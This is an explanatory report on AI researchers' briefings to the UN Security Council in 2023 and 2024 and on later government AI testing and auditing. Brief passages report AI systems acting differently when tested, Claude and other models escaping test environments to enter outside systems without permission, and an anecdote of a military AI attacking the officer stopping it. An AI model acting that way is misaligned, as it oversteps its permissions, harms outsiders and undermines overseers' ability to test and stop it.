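# AI researchers' briefings to the UN Security Council in July 2023 and December 2024

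## How AI researchers came to address the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN member states has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) on 18 July 2023 and another briefing on the subject on 19 December 2024. Two AI specialists spoke each time, Jack Clark and Zeng Yi in 2023 and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li in 2024. They spoke as briefers, whom the Council invites to provide information but who do not vote or take part in negotiations.

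### The presidency and its guests

The presidency of the Security Council passes to a different member each month in the English alphabetical order of country names. The president calls and chairs meetings and approves the provisional agenda. Much of the month's calendar depends on when mandates expire and reports are due, but the president usually adds events on subjects it considers important. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook*, a guide by the independent organisation Security Council Report, the incoming president consults the other members, and all fifteen ambassadors discuss the draft programme over breakfast on the first working day of the month. Members sometimes fail to agree, as in September 2018, when a dispute over a meeting on Nicaragua held up the programme of the American presidency. A member that objects to a subject can also force a vote on the agenda at the start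 of a meeting. This vote is procedural, so the agenda passes with nine votes in favour and the permanent members cannot veto it.

Outside speakers address the Council under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which allows it to invite UN officials or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose" (quoted in Sievers and Daws 2021, *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an update page for their book on Council procedure). In practice, the president proposes the names, and the speakers take their seats unless a member objects. An objection can lead to a procedural vote, in which the invitation needs nine votes and no member has a veto. In October 2020 Russia, as president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, as a briefer on Syria. Three members voted for the invitation, six voted against and six abstained,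 so Bustani did not brief. Sievers and Daws count only two earlier rejections under the rule, in 1981 and 2018.

No member objected to any of the four AI specialists. This is weak evidence of what the Council as a whole thought of them, because an invitation requires only that the presidency want a speaker and that the other fourteen members not object.

### Meetings and what they produce

The format of a Security Council meeting determines who may speak. The Council's current guide to its working methods, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), dates from six days before the second AI session. Under this guide, invited speakers open a "briefing", and Council members may then make statements. In an "open debate", UN members outside the Council may also ask to speak. The guide encourages briefers to stay within fifteen minutes and everyone else within five.

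Both AI sessions were briefings, so the speakers were Secretary-General António Guterres, the two specialists and the Council's fifteen members. Other UN states could only watch. South Korea later chose an open debate, in which other states can also speak, for its own AI meeting. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) previewed that meeting.

An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering of Council members with outside speakers. It is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador and Council president in March 1992. A Croatian priest wanted to give members an eyewitness account of the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Arria could find no formal way for the Council to hear him, so he invited members to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. Any member can convene such a meeting without the consent of all the others, and some members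 stay away. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) explains that there is usually no record or outcome. According to a UN Secretariat note quoted by Sievers and Daws, these meetings "do not constitute an activity of the Council". They can still lead to Council action. Poland organised one on people with disabilities in armed conflict in December 2018, and the Council adopted a resolution on the subject six months later.

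A resolution is the strongest text the Council can adopt. It needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A paragraph in which the Council "decides" something is generally binding, while one in which it "calls upon" states to act is generally a recommendation. A presidential statement is weaker. The president reads it out on behalf of all fifteen members, who must first agree on the text, so any of them can block it. A formal meeting may also produce neither, leaving only a verbatim record of the speeches.

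Both AI sessions took place under a standing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough for almost anything a presidency wants to raise. The subtitle was "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security" in 2023 and "Artificial intelligence" in 2024. Under this item, a presidency can raise AI without anyone having to agree that it deserves a permanent agenda item. The Council returns to a conflict with a UN mission at regular intervals, when a report arrives or a mandate runs out, but a session under the general item creates no such timetable, and the next presidency is free to drop the subject.

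### Technology before July 2023

China convened an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies with Kenya and Mexico on 17 May 2021, where some questions about AI came up. Formal meetings on related subjects followed: cybersecurity on 29 June 2021, technology and peacekeeping on 18 August 2021, and technology and security on 23 May 2022. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives this history in its preview of the July session. The Council had also addressed one narrow use of technology in a resolution of March 2020 and a presidential statement of May 2021, which committed it to using new tools to improve peacekeepers' capabilities and their knowledge of their surroundings.

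These meetings never became a programme. As late as March 2026, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* described the Council's engagement with technology as "limited, fragmented, and politically contested".

The July 2023 meeting was the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that it was holding its first-ever discussion of AI, which is accurate only if one excludes the Arria-formula meeting of 2021, as the Secretariat's definition allows. Three weeks earlier, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, had more precisely called it the first time that the Council would discuss AI "formally on its agenda".

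### The British session, July 2023

Kariuki told PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, that Britain wanted a serious discussion of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how international cooperation could promote its safe use (*The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023). Britain also used the session to promote the first major summit on AI safety, which it planned to host that autumn. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the summit on 7 June, and Security Council Report described the Council meeting as part of a broader British campaign on AI. The UK government's press release on the day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, presented the session as a step towards the summit, and Cleverly publicised the summit while presiding over the Council.

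A presidency explains why it has called a meeting in a concept note, which also contains questions for members to address. The British one, document S/2023/528, came from the ambassador, Barbara Woodward (2023), in her *Letter dated 14 July 2023*. Its three questions were:

- How can Council members promote the safe and responsible development of AI while seizing its opportunities for sustainable development?
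- How can AI improve the UN's own tools for peace and security, and what protection might peace operations and peacebuilders need against its effects?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts and instability worse?

Woodward gave the benefits roughly as much room as the dangers. AI might monitor ceasefires in real time, make mine clearance more accurate, or forecast where people will flee, as in a project of the UN refugee agency. The dangers were disinformation, cyberattacks and help with designing weapons of mass destruction. Woodward also cited warnings from "many leading experts" that more general AI, which did not yet exist, could endanger humanity. The British proposed that the Council affirm the importance of cooperation, take account of AI in its mandates and resolutions, and offer a platform to experts from civil society. These plans were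 more modest than PassBlue's headline suggests and did not have the Council supervise anyone.

The two experts were Clark and Zeng. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists Clark as co-founder of Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, and Zeng under the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The British government announced the names without explaining the choice. Its press release described Zeng as co-director of the China-UK Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, a working tie to Britain that may help explain his selection. Clark did not say why he was invited. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, a post with the text of his speech, Clark (2023) called the invitation an honour and took it as a sign that AI had moved from a policy "backwater" to a concern of the major powers. The choice of one speaker from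 an American company and one from a Chinese research academy was probably deliberate, though no British official is on record as saying so.

### The American session, December 2024

The United States took over the Security Council presidency in December 2024, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration in January. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, Joe Biden's ambassador to the UN, acknowledged at her opening press conference that the month was something of a "bookend". She announced two signature events, one on women, peace and security and one on AI. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Plan of Work for December* (2024), the AI event would build on four years of work, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had sponsored that spring.

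Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the AI session, one of two Council meetings he led that day, on what was likely to be his last trip to the UN in that office. The Associated Press' *Blinken is avoiding Ukraine and the Middle East* (2024) pointed out that neither meeting would focus on those conflicts, over which the Council was deeply divided. AI was an easier subject for the United States, which led the world in developing the technology, according to a Stanford University index cited in ABC News' *Blinken will avoid Ukraine and the Middle East*. The Assembly had also adopted the American resolution by consensus. The timing limited what the session could achieve, because Blinken could present a record and urge the Council to keep working on AI but could not commit the administration that would hold the American seat a month later.

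The Americans circulated a concept note too. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported four of its questions:

- What can the international community do to make sure that people develop and use AI responsibly?
- How can it govern AI in a way that contributes to peace and security and narrows digital divides?
- What more can states do to identify and reduce the risks without creating a patchwork of rules that hampers innovation and keeps the benefits from developing countries?
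- What more can they do to put safeguards on military uses of AI?

The British had asked what the Council and its members should do. These four questions concern "the international community" and "member states" at large, and do not present the Council as an actor. They also raise the drawbacks of inconsistent regulation and the military use of AI, which the British questions had at most implied.

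The UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), the verbatim record, lists LeCun as chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. It lists Li as a professor of computer science at Stanford University, co-director of its Human-Centered AI Institute and a member of the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Li thanked Blinken for the invitation. Blinken praised the "brilliant minds" the Council had just heard, which was the closest anyone at the session came to explaining why they were invited. Both worked at American institutions, so the 2024 list lacked the balance between countries that the 2023 list had offered. It balanced a large company with a university instead, although LeCun held a post in both sectors.

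### AI at the two dates

In July 2023, the AI systems that drew the most attention were chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Guterres told the Council that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. Some chatbots could already take in and produce images and speech as well as text. More specialised systems could beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design components of computer chips. In December 2024, Guterres described models that combined language, images, sound and video and had begun to automate decisions. Blinken said that scientists were using AI to look for drugs against resistant bacteria, and that it had identified new crystal structures that might be used in car batteries. The speakers picked these highlights because they wanted the Council to take AI seriously, so the examples show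 its best results more than its reliability.

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that can then be adapted to many uses. LeCun told the Council that a developer first trains the foundation model, and then somebody fine-tunes it, which means training it further for a particular application. Few organisations have enough data and computing power to train a foundation model, but many more can fine-tune one.

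An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. LeCun and others usually call such models open source. Users can run them on their own machines and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters and lets customers use the model only through its own service.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how people could misuse it and how it fails. For instance, testers might check whether a model that explains biology well would also help someone build a biological weapon.

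## Jack Clark, July 2023: governments must be able to test AI systems

Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, addressed the Council by video link, after Guterres and before Zeng. His main message was that the world could not leave AI's development "solely to private-sector actors" (UN Security Council verbatim record). He said governments should build their own expertise and make powerful AI a project shared across society. He spent most of the briefing explaining why, and ended with one practical proposal, better testing.

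### How the argument runs

Clark began by discussing who builds AI. A decade earlier, the British company DeepMind had taught a system to play old computer games such as Pong and Space Invaders. By 2023, he said, developers were using the same techniques in fusion research and chip design. Image recognition had gone from crude classifiers to systems that inspect goods on production lines and analyse satellite pictures. He expected this progress to continue, with companies still steering it because they have the computers, data and capital.

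Clark pointed to two properties of AI to argue that its commercial control was a matter for the Security Council, although commercial control of a technology is not one in itself. The first is that AI can be misused. For example, a system that helps people understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. Both abilities can rest on the same knowledge, so a developer cannot easily remove only the dangerous one.

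The second property is unpredictability. Clark compared AI developers to people building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Users therefore find uses that the developers never anticipated, and a system may show subtle problems after release that nobody noticed during development. The comparison also helps to explain why he ended with testing, since engineers who cannot calculate how a machine will behave have to run it and measure what it does.

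He then asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that people can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that becomes cheaper and more capable over time. Whoever can make a substitute for human labour and sell it to the world gains political influence, and so far the sellers are companies. This led him to ask who should have access to an "artificial expert", who may create and sell one, and which kinds governments should allow. He called these questions huge and did not answer them.

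Clark also said that anyone with enough money and data could now easily create such an expert, which seems to conflict with his description of the makers as a narrow class. Both can be true if the narrow class trains the foundation models and others only fine-tune them.

Emergency services and armies test people before trusting them with critical work, and Clark asked why AI should be different. The analogy is imperfect because an examiner who passes a nurse or a pilot relies on long experience of which abilities tend to go together in people. That experience makes a good exam result strong evidence of performance on the job. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems, as Clark had just explained with his engines. A nurse's mistakes also harm only that nurse's patients, while every copy of a model shares the same flaw, which makes testing more urgent but a passed test less reassuring.

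The last step in Clark's argument concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who should be regulating it. He argued that a government that cannot test an AI system has to rely on what the developer tells it. This gives the developer the advantage in every negotiation and makes it hard for the government to write rules that hold the developer to account. Clark concluded that sensible regulation starts with the ability to test a system for a given capability or flaw.

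### What Clark asked for and what he left out

Clark's one concrete request is clearer in his own text than in the official record. In his text, Clark says that many countries' policies depend on testing, so governments should invest in better ways to test. In the record, the sentence reads as if countries tested AI systems so that governments could invest in the area. His text also calls work on testing "the most useful thing" to do, while the record has "a useful thing". The Associated Press report in ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023) also has "most useful", so he probably used the stronger wording.

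Clark did not mention the Council or the UN, and he asked for no treaty, new UN body or Council decision. Guterres, who spoke before him, had welcomed calls for a UN entity to help govern AI, inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Clark also did not propose licences, a pause or a legal duty to submit models for testing. Testing starts to restrain a company when a system fails, but he did not say what should happen then.

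These omissions follow from his view of how policy goes wrong. He told the Council that failed regulation starts with "grand policy ideas" that no effective measurement supports. But governments do not always have to measure a danger before they act on it. They can make a company liable for harm that nobody could have predicted, or require it to test its products before anyone agrees on the best method, which gives people a reason to develop one. Clark was more convincing on the narrower point that a government without its own testers cannot check whether a company has complied.

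### Were there no standards in 2023?

Clark said that no standards or even best practices existed for testing the most capable ("frontier") AI systems for discrimination, misuse and safety. He was roughly right about misuse and safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a risk management framework in January 2023, which Clark praised, but it was voluntary and general. It advised organisations to measure risks but did not specify the tests or the pass marks.

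Methods for testing AI systems did exist, however. The non-profit ARC Evals had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of DeepMind, Clark and others published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a plan for finding dangerous capabilities before release. But in July there was no agreement on which of these tests mattered or what results should cause concern.

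Clark overstated the gap on discrimination. Researchers had been publishing tests for bias in language models for several years. That month, New York City began to enforce a law requiring employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. These precedents gave governments a starting point, but they did not amount to a standard for a general chatbot.

### Government testing since the briefing

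Company promises came first. On 21 July 2023, three days after Clark spoke, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, to test their systems before release. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to that month's White House *Fact Sheet* (2024). Like Clark's proposal, the commitments did not say what should happen after a test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the companies promised to assess risks but did not promise to respond to them in any particular way or to withhold a model that exceeded a risk threshold.

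*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report the results of their safety tests to the government if they used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It also required NIST to write guidelines for testing. This came close to what Clark had wanted, although the companies still ran the tests.

Britain and the United States then set up public bodies to do some of the testing themselves. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the summit that Cleverly had publicised in the Council. The institute grew out of a government taskforce that predated Clark's briefing. The American institute was part of NIST, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That November, sixteen months after Clark's briefing, the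 two institutes published joint tests of a new version of Claude, the model made by Clark's company. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, a month before the Council's second AI session. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose new rules on generative AI Clark had also welcomed, was not a member. Several members ran a trial joint test of one open-weight model, partly to learn how much small differences in method change a score.

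Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. Testing continued under the new government, with less talk of safety. Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Trump's July 2025 AI plan prioritized evaluations and national security assessments, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an AI policy database. A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) listed model evaluations and new standards among federal agencies' work in response.

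Clark's hope that governments would "come together" found less support in Washington. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) named "the rejection of global governance" as a theme of the American delegation's remarks in February 2026.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers can choose whether to take part. An earlier draft allowed ninety days, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order assigned the design of the review to a group led by the National Security Agency, which De Mooy called secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition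 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, asked Trump to publish the framework. Secret tests can reduce the information advantage that Clark described, since officials learn what a model can do. They do little to help companies earn the world's trust, which was his other aim, because the public and other governments cannot see the results.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

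The newest American arrangement relies on auditors whom the companies hire. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic among them, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
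- an internal team that checks those controls
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in similar words in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

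In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees only have to "aim" to meet by the January date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

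The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

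Clark's 2023 complaint still applies to the audits, because they have no agreed standard and the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. He wanted governments to be able to test AI systems. The accord gives that task to a contractor and creates no regulatory requirements that a bad result could trigger. The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the most serious risks.

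### What tests can and cannot show

Tests can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe. If a system completes a cyberattack in a realistic exercise, the testers know that it can. If it fails, they learn much less, because they may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a more determined user might succeed. The result also applies only to the version tested, and someone may later fine-tune the model or connect it to new software.

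Behaviour is harder to test than ability because a model can act differently when it treats the situation as a test. Testing can also go wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, Clark's company, reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents.

The incidents support Clark's warning about problems that developers fail to notice, but complicate his remedy. The tests uncovered behaviour that nobody had authorised, but they also harmed outsiders. Testing powerful systems has itself become a source of risk, which Clark did not mention in 2023. A government that runs its own tests has to manage that risk too.

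In an essay of October 2025, which the blogger disktnk (2025) quotes, Clark still wrote that "we do not fully understand" AI systems, although developers test each larger one. The tests he mentioned show that the systems keep getting better at economically useful work. He also urged people in AI policy to spend less time on the details of the technology and more on listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. His briefing had treated accountability mainly as a matter of measurement, and the essay gives the public a larger part in it.

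### The conflict of interest

Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI company, and could gain in at least two ways from his advice on how governments should restrain such companies. First, a company that already employs specialists can bear the cost of testing more easily than a newcomer. The Associated Press report of the session attributed this view to unnamed sceptics, who thought that regulation could favour rich early movers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The report did not apply the point to Anthropic, but the same reasoning does. Second, a call to measure first and regulate afterwards can postpone binding rules for as long as the measurements remain immature.

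Clark argued against leaving AI to firms like his own. He named Anthropic's Claude among the products of "corporate interests", told governments that companies had an information advantage over them, and warned of regulatory capture. He went further in the post that accompanied his speech, writing that even if developers fully solved safety, a concentration of power over AI could cause so much instability that the achievement "may not mean much". He acknowledged that some people would find this controversial, since many in AI policy put safety above the distribution of power.

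This reply answers a charge of crude lobbying, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, because a person can sincerely warn about corporate power and still prefer remedies his company can accept. Clark asked only that governments provide money and expertise, and he proposed no specific obligation that would have burdened Anthropic. But his account of the information advantage is more credible because it went against his employer's interest, and governments' later reliance on voluntary access to models supports it.

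Clark also drew criticism for what he left out. *Thoughts on yesterday's UN Security Council meeting on AI*, posted by Greg on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after the meeting, estimated that the risk of extinction from uncontrollable AI had received about 1% of the time. Greg, who wanted a global treaty against developing such systems, also raised Clark's silence on the subject with him on Twitter. The percentage is a campaigner's guess, but Clark, who spoke of biological weapons and chaotic behaviour, did not mention human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a public statement on that risk in May.

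Clark also presents governments as investors, testers and regulators, but never as developers whose own AI systems might need testing. This is a large gap in a speech to the Security Council, whose permanent members have some of the world's most powerful armed forces.

The Council's procedure does little to correct for a briefer's interests. Members knew Clark worked at Anthropic because the president introduced him by his position there, but rule 39 does not require briefers to state their financial interests or the Council to hear a second speaker who challenges the first. Zeng, who spoke next, came from a research academy and had different concerns. Members could discount what Clark said or borrow from it, as Switzerland did later in the meeting. The Council invited Anthropic again in 2026, when Amodei briefed it.

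## Zeng Yi, July 2023: extinction risk and a Council working group

Zeng Yi spoke directly after Clark and offered the Council his "personal view" of AI as a force for good in peace and security. Unlike Clark, who had concentrated on companies, Zeng did not discuss them. He told the Council that AI could cause the extinction of humanity, a risk Clark had not mentioned. He also suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI, whereas Clark had asked nothing of the Council itself.

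The word "personal" matters because Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. The Singapore Conference on AI's later biography, *Yi ZENG* (2025), also lists him as a board member of China's National Governance Committee for Next Generation Artificial Intelligence. But he spoke at Britain's invitation, and the Chinese ambassador made a separate statement later in the meeting.

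Zeng began with the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015. He said that most projects applying AI to these goals deal with education or health care, and very few deal with biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted governments to use AI to spot disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks rather than attack them. Defence is harder to separate from attack than he implied, because software that finds a weakness in a network can help someone repair it or break in. Zeng's own team had built a system that looks for similarities and differences among UNESCO World Heritage Sites, to show that cultures have more in common than people think.

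### Why machines should not decide

Zeng's main claim about current AI, including chatbots, was that it processes information but has "no real understanding" and is therefore not truly intelligent (UN Security Council record). He concluded that people cannot trust it as a responsible agent in decisions. He said they may use it as an assistant, but it should never replace human judgement.

He applied this to three kinds of decision. AI should not directly decide whether people live or die, even though states had not yet agreed on rules for lethal autonomous weapons. It should not conduct diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries, because it might amplify human failings such as deception and distrust. Humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Zeng recalled the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which the five permanent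 members had jointly affirmed in January 2022.

A lack of understanding does not by itself rule out trust. Passengers trust an autopilot, which understands nothing, because engineers have tested it for a narrow task and a pilot can take over. Zeng's argument is stronger for decisions that nobody can test in advance, such as how to respond to an ambiguous radar signal in a crisis. It is also stronger if it rests on his word "responsible", because a machine cannot answer for a wrongful death, however well it performs. On that reading, the objection would hold even if a future system understood what it was doing.

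Zeng also criticised chatbots for writing "I think" and "I suggest" when there is no "I" in the model. He said AI should "never, ever pretend to be human", a line that Switzerland quoted later in the meeting. The complaint fits the rest of the speech, because someone who mistakes a program for a person may also assume it has a person's judgement and rely on it for the decisions that Zeng wanted to reserve for humans.

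Zeng asked for human control of AI-enabled weapons to be "adequate, effective and responsible". He did not define these words, but he gave cognitive overload as one example of what goes wrong. An operator who must approve dozens of targets in a few minutes cannot examine each one, so the approval means little even though a human is formally in charge. This is a useful correction to the common demand for a "human in the loop", which a military could meet by having someone press a button. Zeng did not say how much time or information an operator needs, or who would check. He also wanted to prevent the spread of AI-enabled weapons altogether, because he thought people were very likely to abuse them.

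### Two routes to extinction

Zeng said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. His own published version of the briefing, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), separates his reasons more clearly than the official record does.

Zeng said the near-term danger is that people have found no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that such a system would not know what death or life means. He did not explain how this could lead to extinction, but his remarks on diplomacy suggest one way. An AI system that negotiates or advises might deepen distrust between states until they go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Even a nuclear war might leave survivors, so his reasoning supports a warning of catastrophe better than one of extinction.

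The long-term danger comes from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every respect. Zeng said that nobody has given such a system a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. He added that people may first have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

Zeng explained the thinking behind that last point in a lecture at Peking University in November 2025. According to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he compared humans facing a superintelligence to ants facing humans. When he asked a chatbot about ants, it typically listed ways to use them, such as in medicine or jam. He asked the audience whether they had ever thought of protecting ants, given their overwhelming power over them. If people treat weaker creatures as material, they can hardly expect a more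 powerful being that learns from them to treat people better.

The analogy also shows a gap in the argument. Most people have no wish to exterminate ants, and ants have survived us. A being with no reason to protect humans does not necessarily have a reason to harm them. For the danger to be serious, the superintelligence must also have a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as acquiring land, energy or computing power, and people must be unable to stop it. Zeng addressed the first condition when he took questions after the lecture, imagining an AI system that is ordered to finish a huge calculation at any cost and eliminates humans to monopolise the computers.

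MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that, before he briefed the Council, Zeng had signed both the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and that May's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. MIRI is an American research institute that warns of extinction from AI. Zeng did not ask the Council for a pause. LeCun took the opposite view of existential risk when he briefed the Council in 2024.

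### Can a system without intelligence be that dangerous?

Zeng's two main claims seem to conflict, since it is odd to fear that present AI could end the human race if it is not truly intelligent.

Zeng's view of the long-term risk does not conflict with his judgement that today's systems lack understanding, because the risk comes from later systems, which may be different. His judgement may suggest that superintelligence is some way off, but he thought that a solution could also take decades, which is a reason to start early.

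The near-term risk does concern systems like today's. The best reading is that harm does not require understanding, and that "not truly intelligent" is one of Zeng's reasons for alarm. A virus can kill millions without understanding anything, and software that learns which posts keep people scrolling can exploit their anger without understanding anger. In Zeng's view, the lack of understanding even adds to the danger, because a system that does not understand death has no reason to hesitate before causing it. People also add to the danger when they mistake fluent language for judgement and hand over decisions.

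Zeng has kept to both claims. In an interview before the 2025 lecture he again said that AI lacks substantive understanding, and answering a question afterwards he said that current systems already pose "substantive threats to humanity". His evidence for the threat was weaker than his reasoning. He told the students of a "true case" in which a military AI system ordered to eliminate targets at all costs tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. The story closely resembles one that an American air force colonel told in 2023 and soon afterwards described as a thought experiment. Zeng gave no details that would let anyone check his version.

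Whether Zeng is right that AI systems lack understanding is still an open question. They have become much more capable since 2023, and "information-processing tool" now covers a wide range of abilities. But neither his warning nor his advice on weapons depends on the answer. A system that plans well without understanding anything would worry him at least as much as one that plans badly.

### A working group of the Security Council

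Zeng suggested that the Council "consider the possibility" of a working group on AI for peace and security, which would deal with near-term and long-term problems. He argued that experts could work more flexibly and scientifically than the Council, agree more easily on technical matters, and then help members make decisions.

Article 29 of the UN Charter allows the Council to establish whatever "subsidiary organs" it considers necessary for its work, including working groups. The working groups normally consist of all fifteen Council members, meet in private and decide by consensus. A 2023 chart by Security Council Report lists six of them, all chaired by elected members. Ghana led the one on peacekeeping, Mozambique the one on preventing conflict in Africa, Malta the one on children and armed conflict, and Gabon the one on international tribunals. The other two dealt with terrorism and with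 the Council's own procedures. The tribunals group dates from 2000, the peacekeeping group from 2001 and the group on conflict prevention in Africa from 2002, according to a list on the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

The Council created its working group on children and armed conflict through resolution 1612 in 2005. According to the group's UN page, it reviews reports on armed forces and groups that recruit or use children, recommends steps against them and proposes tasks for peacekeeping missions. A working group on AI could similarly have reviewed reports of AI use in particular conflicts and suggested wording for mandates and sanctions.

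But Zeng probably meant something slightly different. In Council language, an "expert" is often a diplomat who handles a subject for a national mission. Zeng spoke of consensus "from a scientific and technical point of view", which suggests he meant scientists. Fifteen diplomats would not have provided that consensus without outside help. Scientists could have, but the Council would have needed a procedure for choosing them, and members might have distrusted a panel that other governments had picked.

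In principle, the Council can create a working group fairly easily, because it can treat the decision as procedural, like a vote on its agenda, and the veto does not apply. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the US State Department's published records, describes a precedent. In September 1959 the Council voted ten to one, with the Soviet Union opposed, to send a subcommittee of four members to investigate the situation in Laos. The other ten members had already ruled that the matter was procedural. That ruling was contentious because the powers that sponsored the Charter had declared in 1945 that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. A purely advisory group on AI would be easier to defend as procedural than a mission to examine a conflict.

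Creating the group by a narrow vote would achieve little, because working groups decide by consensus and a permanent member that opposed the group could join it and block every conclusion. The Council therefore needs near-general agreement for the group to be useful.

### What happened to the proposal

Zeng's proposed working group needed a Council member to sponsor it, but none did, and none of the fifteen members mentioned it in their statements that day. The only working group they discussed was one the General Assembly had already set up on the security of information technology. Brazil, Ghana, Malta and Russia referred to that group, and Russia warned against duplicating its work.

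States have since taken other steps instead of creating the working group Zeng suggested. In October 2024 the Council adopted a presidential statement on scientific developments. Early drafts apparently mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists who could give the Council evidence, but members removed these passages before adoption, according to Security Council Report. At the end of 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the Stimson Center welcomed the joint statement as an opening for interested members, but the statement created no body. States instead took military AI to the General Assembly, which agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international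 peace and security*.

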